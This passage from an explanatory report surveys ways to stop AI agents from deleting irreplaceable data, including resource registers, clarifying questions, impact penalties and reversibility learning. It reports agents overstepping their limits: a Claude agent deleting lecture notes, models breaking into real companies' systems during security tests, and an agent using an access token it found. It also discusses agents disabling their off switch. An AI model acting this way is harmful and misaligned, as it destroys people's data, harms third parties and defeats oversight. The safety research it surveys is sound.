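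Developers could use the same idea in training. Whoever builds a simulated company knows where every copy is, so a program could try to restore everything on the company's list after each run and reduce the model's reward for each failure. That would reward the result the owner cares about, whichever command the agent used. It would also catch an agent that deleted two copies of the same data one after the other. The reward would also need to penalize using storage and people's time, or the model could get the full reward by copying everything and asking about every file.

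The builders would also have to keep the model from guessing which folders are irreplaceable. If every irreplaceable folder in training had a name like "contracts" and every disposable one a name like "cache", the model could learn the names and never check for copies. Some folders called "backup" would have to hold the only copy, and some important-looking ones would need a tested duplicate. In the rental firm's case, the register shows that nobody has backed up the scanned contracts, but the folder doesn't, so a model would have to learn to open the register first to earn the reward reliably.

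## Where these methods fail in unfamiliar environments

Many of the places where agents work have no up-to-date register of resources. An agent may be running on somebody's laptop, or in a company that last updated its records two years ago. The ratings, dependency maps and lineage records are then missing or wrong, and the agent can't do anything about this until it notices.

### No record at all

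William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (6 November 2026). Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which syncs files between devices. He could not have recovered them from a service that synced the deletion and kept no old versions.

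Few people keep an inventory of their own computer, so an agent's lookups for an owner, tier or approver all come back empty, which is the sign of this failure. The agent can still infer limits from the task. For example, renumbering pages requires editing documents but shouldn't change the number of files. Before starting, the agent or its platform can list the kinds of change the task needs, then stop if a command goes beyond them. This wouldn't help with a request to free up disk space, because that task requires deleting files.

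### Records that have gone out of date

A wrong record can do more damage than a missing one, because it gives the agent no reason to stop. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation's records can mislead a planner by omitting rules, being out of date or containing errors.

Suppose the rental firm's live database failed one Saturday and the engineers ran the business from the staging copy until Monday. The register still lists that copy as disposable, although it now holds the only record of the weekend's bookings. Developers refresh the staging copy on the first of each month, but somebody wrote to it on Sunday. An agent can spot this conflict between the register and the resource by comparing the dates of the last refresh and the last write.

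Other errors leave no visible conflict, so ratings need an expiry date. If 2% of correct ratings become wrong each month, more than a fifth will be wrong after a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215). An agent that treated ratings older than six months as unknown would keep the share of wrong ratings it relies on below about 11%, but it would have to ask more questions.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

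Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examines how the models misjudged where they were.

The researchers took each tool result that Claude Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed it alone to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for an unreleased research model, 66% compared with 31%, partly because Anthropic counted only the period when that model was debating the question.

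Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence but misread it in the middle of a long task. When the researchers edited the results to make it clearer that the system was real, the model's output mentioned this possibility more often, but the model carried on at about the same rate. It dropped its plan reliably only when the results included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier.

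Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders for these measurements. The tasks also called for attacks, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake during routine work when, by its own account, it guessed that a volume belonged only to staging.

An agent should be suspicious when it has to explain a result away, such as a real customer's name in what should be a test system. A fresh instance without the task's history could then judge the evidence. The platform can also repeat the task's limits just before each destructive call and label every result with the environment it came from. That label has to come from the system the agent is about to change, because in these incidents the false statement was in the prompt.

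Agents also need a way to abandon a broken task. The researchers told the research model that it could end such a task without penalty, then replayed the incident from the point where its target had disappeared. The model stopped within four turns in every run. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of runs.

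### Other people's property

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to target the company, the model went ahead much less often.

An agent can recognize a stranger's resource by an account, domain or owner that isn't the user's. It should check account identifiers, which are harder to confuse than names, against a list of what the user controls, and leave alone anything that isn't on the list. The break-even rule for asking questions doesn't apply here, because the rental firm may accept a small risk to its own data but not to a stranger's.

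A register that records only who manages each resource misses other people's data stored in the user's own account, such as photographs a customer uploaded to contest a damage charge. The register also needs a field for whose data each resource holds.

### Value that no business process shows

Lecture notes, family photographs and last year's river-level readings can all be valuable even if no service depends on them, so the best signs of their value are in the content. An agent can open a few files and consider whether anyone could recreate them. Photographs and signed papers are easy to recognise, but a column of river readings may look exactly like the output of a test script. A court dispute can also oblige a firm to keep documents whose content looks worthless, so before a bulk deletion the agent should ask whoever handles the firm's legal affairs whether any such duty applies.

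### Several agents at once

Even if agents share a list of their deletions, an agent may check that a second copy of a file exists and then delete the first copy five minutes later. Suppose 19 other agents are working on the same storage, and each has a 1% chance of deleting the second copy in those five minutes. The chance that the second copy is gone by then is 17% (1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17).

The agent can check for changes since it last read the storage, but another deletion could still happen just after it checks. It is safer for the platform to reserve the second copy so that no other agent can delete it until the first deletion is finished. The reservation should expire in case the agent crashes. It only restricts deletions made through the platform, so an employee with a script could still delete the reserved copy.

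### Treating the instruction as evidence

Alignment researchers studied a general form of this problem before language models could act as agents. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to reach a target by crossing grass and dirt. Its designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each route, and tests it on maps with only those terrains. When the robot later encounters lava, the formula does not penalise it, because the designer never thought of lava.

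A robot that takes the formula literally may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, and assume that designers tend to choose formulas that work well where they test them:

P(stated formula | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β stands for how good the designer is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true goal, given the formula. The test maps had no lava, so a goal that heavily penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in testing as one that rewards it. The formula therefore provides no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

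In this invented example, each square of dirt costs one point, and the robot considers three possible values for a square of lava:

| Value of lava | Shortcut: 4 dirt, 1 lava | Detour: 8 dirt |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

An uncertain robot that maximised average reward would still take the shortcut through the lava. To avoid the lava, it also has to plan for the worst case, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did.

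Inverse Reward Design tested its method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava if the designer had based the reward function on those readings, but did worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to sort terrain into the known types and based the reward function on its labels. The labels are not a simple weighted sum of the readings, which made it harder to infer which goals fitted the designer's reward function and how uncertain to be about them. The designers were simulated, and the method has to solve a planning problem many times over, which would be impractical in a large environment.

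The same reasoning applies to an instruction like "reduce the storage bill". If the manager was thinking of caches and old logs, the instruction is no evidence about whether an unlabelled folder can be deleted, and the agent should not treat it as permission. However, a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop that idea.

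### Inferring preferences from the state of a place

An agent can also learn from what people have left intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice tells to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgot to mention it. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is unbroken, so she has probably been avoiding it on purpose.

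Suppose somebody who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of all walks across the room, and somebody who does care would break it on 1%. The robot starts with even odds. If it knows that Alice has crossed once, the probability that she cares is:

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.5) ≈ 66%

After ten crossings, the probability is 0.99¹⁰ ÷ (0.99¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰), or about 99.9%. The robot learns almost nothing from the carpet, because walking on it leaves no trace.

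The full method does not choose between two types of person. It considers every path that could have led to the present state, assumes that Alice usually chose actions that served her goals, and finds the goals that make this state most likely. The robot then adds those goals to its instructions. Shah and colleagues compared this with following the instructions literally and with penalising any change to the starting state:

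| Small test world | Literal instructions | Penalty on any change | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that the robot must not break | Fails | Fails: breaks the train to keep it in place | Succeeds |
| Apples to collect, with no instruction to do so | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, not mentioned in the instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
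| Vase far from Alice's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

In the last world, Alice would never have walked near the vase whether she cared about it or not, so its survival is no evidence that she cares, and the robot breaks it. Penalizing the robot for making states unreachable, another proposal from alignment research, protects the vase. The inference method also protects it when the robot doesn't know where Alice started, because some of her possible routes then lead past the vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), which introduces a version of the method for deep learning, reports the same behaviour in these worlds, including the failure.

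The method can also infer false preferences from what is missing. In the battery world, one of two batteries was missing, and the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run but also, wrongly, that she disliked batteries. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot the rules of each world and a list of features that might matter, which an agent on an unfamiliar server would not have.

The survival of the rental firm's unlabelled folder is evidence that somebody wants it only if anybody has had a reason to delete it. If staff have cleared out old folders three times, deleting half of them each time, its survival raises the probability that somebody wants it from 50% to about 89%. If nobody has ever cleared out the storage, the folder's 14 months there are no evidence either way, as with the vase that Alice never passed.

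Language models can draw similar conclusions from ordinary clues, but in early 2026 they did so unreliably. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated limits. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space presumably doesn't want it to delete active projects or files without a backup. The agent could discover these limits by exploring the simulated phone but could not ask the user about them. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the 56 tasks with a risk of serious irreversible harm, at 50.0%.

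The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the scores don't represent everyday performance. Newer models may also do better. When a model met only some of a task's requirements, a common fault was acting without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. Similarly, an agent that never checks for backups can't use the lack of them to judge whether a resource is replaceable.

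### Choosing which questions to ask

When an agent can't tell from its surroundings whether a resource is irreplaceable, it has to ask, and it should choose its questions carefully. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features an agent could change into free, locked and unknown. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise. Asking about all of them would be "unbearably tedious", so the method narrows them down in two stages.

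The method first discards every feature that the best plan would leave alone regardless of the user's answer. For example, deleting a tiny unlabelled file would save nothing, so an agent cutting a storage bill leaves it locked without asking about it.

The method then compares the remaining questions by *regret*, which is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different question. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the rental firm has an unlabelled archive that costs 40 dollars a month and unlabelled disk snapshots that cost 30, and the agent may ask about only one. If it asks about the archive, the worst outcome is that the firm needs the archive but would have given up the snapshots, a regret of 30 dollars. If it asks about the snapshots, the worst outcome is that the firm needs them but would have given up the archive, a regret of 40 dollars,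 so the agent should ask about the archive.

With two items, the calculation just means asking about the bigger one. It becomes useful when a plan needs several permissions at once, because permission to move a box doesn't help if the door behind it has to stay shut.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The robot could ask one question covering a few carpets. The method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only some of them. The robot always had at least one safe route to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers the case where the robot starts without a known safe route. Its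 method tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues tested language models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, that leave out facts only a human operator knows. A program measures how much each fact matters by regret, or how much even the safest plan could lose if the agent doesn't know the fact. Some facts are paired with a similar one that doesn't matter. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline matters, but a similar deadline for vehicle 2 doesn't change the best plan.

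The four models' first plans were unworkable in 5% to 28% of tasks when they had every fact from the start, and in 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the missing facts. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the paired facts that did not, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the ones that mattered. The tasks did not involve deleting anything, but an agent with an unlabelled disk also has to work out which facts could change its plan.

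The human operators also often left out needed information. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. An agent told only that its plan is wrong still doesn't know which resource it must protect.

Agents seem to do better when they explicitly calculate the value of a question before asking it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model imagine several things the user might mean, simulate the answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement outweighed the penalty for asking. In simulated household tasks, this model satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to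 a higher reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not make them more careful. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar calculation in four other domains and found that it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant also learned to act first when the user could easily correct it afterwards. That is sensible for a draft email, but before deleting something, an assistant has to account for the chance that the deletion can't be undone.

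Asking fewer questions is not always better. In *LHAW* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question on one set of office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of trials. But GPT-5.2, which asked the most, raised its success rate on a set of coding tasks by 22 points to 91%.

### What it costs to treat every unknown as irreplaceable

The simplest safe default is to treat anything unlabelled as irreplaceable. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does much the same for tools, putting those with no record in its strictest class. This restricts the agent little when nearly everything has a label, but the restrictions grow quickly as labels become scarcer.

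Suppose the rental firm's agents do 30 tasks a day, and each task has to change 40 resources. If the agents come across unlabelled resources at random and ask about each one, the figures are:

| Share of resources without a label | Tasks with no questions | Questions a day | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 12 | $60 |
| 5% | 13% | 60 | $300 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 240 | $1,200 |
| 50% | Practically none | 600 | $3,000 |

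If nobody is available to answer, the second column also gives the share of tasks the agents can finish. With one resource in twenty unlabelled, 87% of the day's tasks would stop.

The answers would also get worse as the number of questions grew. Only about 5% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command that came after 50 or more other requests, and the rental firm's agents would ask 50 questions a day if just over 4% of resources were unlabelled. If one employee answered them all, the default would probably protect much less than it appears to.

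At 40 cents each, copying the 240 unlabelled resources in the third row would cost 96 dollars a day instead of 1,200. The agent can copy only resources that the user owns and that the task covers. Copying also puts personal data in a second place from which it could leak, and the firm has to remember to delete it there too.

The firm can also have the agents add every answer to the register. Suppose it has 2,000 resources, 400 of them unlabelled, and the agents are equally likely to need any resource. They would ask about 181 questions on the first day and 99 on the second, and after five days only about 20 resources would still be unlabelled. Labelling all 400 would cost 2,000 dollars, which is less than the cost of two days of questions if the answers weren't saved.

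## Impact measures that penalise lost options

Alignment researchers have proposed protecting resources without labelling them, by adding an *impact measure* to the agent's objective. An impact measure discourages side effects by penalising the agent according to how much it changes the world. Some impact measures penalise the agent for losing options, which are things that were possible before it acted and no longer are. The designer then doesn't have to list everything the agent must not break.

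Researchers have mostly tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are small simulated maps where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learn by reinforcement learning. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the common form of the penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The *baseline* is the state of the world against which the measure compares the agent's effects. The deviation measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight β sets how much the deviation counts relative to the task.

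A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible actions. Suppose one agent could save a few steps by knocking over a vase, and another has to break eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the reward for the omelette, whereas the ban would forbid both.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each can give the agent a reason to do something its designer doesn't want:

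| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Main fault | Example at the rental firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent gains by preventing other people's changes | The agent stops a developer from deleting an old test database |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent gains by reversing the results of its own task | The agent saves the scanned contracts from a faulty clean-up job, collects its reward and deletes them |
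| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Delayed effects go unpunished | The agent sets a 30-day deletion timer, and by day 30 the deletion counts as what would have happened anyway |

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld for each of the first two faults. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi, but when the baseline was the starting state, penalties for lost options led it to take the sushi off the belt. In the other, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

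*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove the incentive to offset. The agent receives the penalty for each action once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later. To cover delayed effects, a program compares two simulated futures. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing more. In the other, it does nothing from the start. For the deletion timer, these futures differ from day 30, so the agent is penalised when it sets the timer, provided the simulation runs that far.

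The simulations can also leave an agent with little reason to undo a hazard it has created. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. An agent that pauses the rental firm's nightly backups to move the database would likewise have little reason to turn them back on.

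The simulation also assumes that the agent abandons its plan after one step. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing. Under this assumption, a database migration that stops the old server before starting the new one would look like a permanent outage. Lindner et al. suggest simulating what the agent plans to do next instead.

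Some offsetting is therefore useful. The agent should turn the backups on again but should not delete the contracts it has just saved. One proposal is to use the plain inaction baseline and also reward the agent for every moment the task stays finished. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear end, that a large enough reward could outweigh new side effects, and that the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off. They prefer to protect the effects of completing the task and let the agent reverse the steps it took along the way. This requires a model of cause and effect, and they leave open how to apply the idea to tasks without a clear goal.

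Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A penalty measured against that crash would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee on the seats, which does less damage. A designer can choose a safer default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues expect a default that works for every task to be hard to define.

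### Relative reachability

The designer also has to decide how to measure deviation. The simplest measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline, but any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task requires one irreversible step, further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, *relative reachability*, instead averages the loss over every possible state of the world:

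d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't. The "max" means newly opened options don't cancel out lost ones.

Suppose the world consists of three files, and the agent can delete them but not create them. Each file is either present or gone, which gives eight combinations (2³), and at first the agent can reach all of them. With all three files present as the baseline, the penalties are:

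| What the agent has deleted | Combinations it can still reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| One file without a backup | 4 | 0.5 |
| Two files without backups | 2 | 0.75 |
| All three files without backups | 1 | 0.875 |
| One file with a tested backup | 8 | 0 |

With the backup, the penalty is zero because the agent can restore the file. Without one, the penalty is 0.5 whichever file the agent deletes, so deleting the scanned contracts is penalised no more than deleting an old log.

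Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. If the four combinations that include the contracts counted nine times as much as the others, the penalty for deleting the contracts would be 36 ÷ 40 = 0.9. But the penalty for deleting the log would still be 0.5, because half of the heavily weighted combinations include the log too. To make the log's penalty small, somebody would also have to lower the weight of every combination that includes it, which amounts to rating the files one by one.

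The measure handles duplicates well. Suppose the world holds only two copies of one file, and the agent can make a new copy from either. Deleting the first copy incurs no penalty, because the agent can recreate it. Deleting the second incurs a penalty of 0.75, because the agent can then no longer reach three of the four combinations. An agent that recalculated the penalty before each deletion would detect that the remaining copy had become irreplaceable.

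A more detailed version also accounts for recovery time by setting R to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to reach a state and γ is slightly less than 1. In the three-file example, with γ = 0.99, deleting a file that takes 20 steps to restore incurs a penalty of about 0.09, compared with about 0.5 for a file that cannot be restored.

Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures, averaging each over 20 runs. In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can take a short route and push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route and push it aside. Both routes are strictly irreversible, because the agent always ends up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner when using the simple measure, with every baseline, but took the longer route when using relative reachability. Relative reachability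 with the stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds.

For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that gave the best results by the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. A real designer would lack this advantage, because scoring an agent that way requires already knowing which side effects to forbid.

### Attainable utility preservation

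Turner and colleagues measure lost options by goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it does not pursue, and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The weight λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the total for doing nothing keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different worlds.

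For example, suppose the rental firm's agent has three auxiliary goals, with invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the contracts | Move them to an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve an old contract | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Produce the sales report | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Store a new backup | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total change | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Total change ÷ 20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the penalty is 0.37 for deleting the contracts and 0.07 for archiving them. If either action earns a task reward of 0.3 for saving space, the agent's net reward is −0.07 for deleting and +0.23 for archiving, so it archives them.

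The goals in this example include the contracts by design, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. As few as five were enough in their experiments, apparently because damage that hinders one goal tends to hinder many others.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses, so the agent in the example is penalised for the extra storage space. An agent about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables its own off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Penalising gains could also deter an agent from picking up a powerful access token it finds, as the agent at PocketOS did. However, it would also penalise improvements, such as restoring a file somebody had lost.

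Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody:

| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Without simulated futures | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
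| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty on losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The results show what each part of the design contributes, but they don't show that measuring options by goals works better than measuring them by states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains. The full method also relied on a perfect model of each world, and no agent working on a company's servers has one.

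### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. After the current task, the agent earns extra reward for how easily it could do a second, unknown task. For a future task i in a predictable world, that reward is proportional to:

γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)

Nᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the present state, and N′ᵢ is the number it would take from the baseline. The formula uses the larger number, and the method averages the result over all the tasks. Using the larger number means the agent gets no credit for preserving something that would have disappeared anyway, so it has no reason to take the customer's sushi. In predictable worlds, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

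The researchers counted how often the agent interfered or caused side effects in each episode (one attempt at the task). They added worlds in which the agent has to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where they get stuck:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box wedged | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
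| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The task was to collect coins, which is irreversible, so the agent rewarded for being able to return to the start lost that reward as soon as it collected one. After that, its reward gave it no incentive to be careful with the boxes. The exact future-tasks method prevented all the side effects in the worlds it could handle, but a world with three boxes and three coins was too large for it. The neural network could handle that world but left about a third of the side effects.

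The results also depend on which future tasks the designer includes. The researchers drew ten at a time, with every possible state equally likely to be the goal. In the three-file world, half of all states include the contracts, so the chance that none of the ten goals would need them is 1 in 1,024. But the same odds apply to the old log. If the designer drew tasks from the firm's everyday work, and one task in a thousand needed an old contract, ten draws would include such a task about 1% of the time. The agent would then usually have no reason to keep the contracts.

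### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, while the researchers separately measure how much it disturbs other patterns, which are coloured green. According to the paper, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

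Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made that attempt with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress a picture of the world into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
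| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 27.8% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% as many |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in two of them the agent also earned more reward. This is the best evidence that the approach can work outside tiny gridworlds, because SafeLife has billions of possible states and the auxiliary goal contained no information about what the researchers wanted to protect. But more than a quarter of the damage remained even in the best case. The researchers tested the agents only in the environments they were trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments.

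An agent with a simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state did less damage when removing patterns and when there were more green cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

### Learning from experience what can be undone

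The methods described so far require knowledge, or an estimate, of which states the agent can reach. Other researchers have trained agents to learn whether an action can be undone, whereas a system like POLAR relies on records that people have written.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies (learned rules for choosing actions) together. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, puts everything back afterwards. Before each step of the task, the agent estimates how well the reset policy could recover. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset would work. When it falls below a threshold, the agent skips the step and the reset policy takes over.

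In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to reset the world 78% less often, and it did not slow learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half as many manual resets.

These results concern the effort of training robots, where someone has to pick up the puck after a failed reset. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent may take a step even if it has a 60% chance of being unable to undo it. The threshold for the scanned contracts would need to be far closer to 1. The reset policy also makes mistakes early in training, when it has seen few failures, so an agent would have to learn on disposable copies of the firm's data. Because the goal is to return to the starting state, Krakovna and colleagues' objections to that baseline apply here too.

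*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility without a second policy, by training a model to put pairs of events from an agent's past into chronological order. If two events occur in either order, the agent can probably get back from one to the other, but if they always occur in the same order, an irreversible step probably separates them. In the rental firm's logs, files might move from the main disk to the archive and back, but a permanently deleted folder would never reappear. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent needs such a shortcut because it usually has no model of its surroundings good enough to work out what it can reverse.

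The order of events is still indirect evidence. If nobody has needed to restore a backup, deletion will look irreversible even though the backup works. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent trained where administrators routinely restored deleted folders would learn that deletion is reversible, and could apply that lesson at a company with no backups.

Later work has tried to improve on the method. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises it for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and for using one threshold for every kind of action, and adds an explicit way to roll back mistakes. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when an agent has reached a state it can't leave and needs a person's help. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) adds a benchmark to research on learning without manual resets.

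### Large worlds and imperfect predictions

Relative reachability compares every state with every other state. If each of the rental firm's eight resources is either present or gone, there are 256 states and 65,536 pairs, and each further resource quadruples the number of pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states, while Turner and colleagues use auxiliary goals, which avoid comparing pairs. Both methods make the calculation feasible, but the safety of the contracts then depends on whether the sample or the goals happen to involve them.

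Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects. If an agent restarts the rental firm's website for ten seconds, some customers book a different car, and every later record differs from what it would have been. A penalty on all these differences would discourage the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing how likely outcomes are with and without the action, instead of comparing two exact futures. The restart would hardly change the expected number of bookings, so the penalty would be small. They knew of no working version of this idea.

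An impact measure needs some notion of value as well as size. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, an agent that measured its impact in gigabytes would rather delete the firm's encryption key than its cache.

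Naiff and Goel (2023) agree in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, that a measure of impact has to reflect what people care about, but argue that such a measure is easier to learn than human values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an action is good can often agree that it is major. Designers can also be cautious and count an action as high-impact if anyone affected considers it so. The agent would then sometimes hold back unnecessarily, but it would be less likely to do serious harm. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on human ratings of impact.

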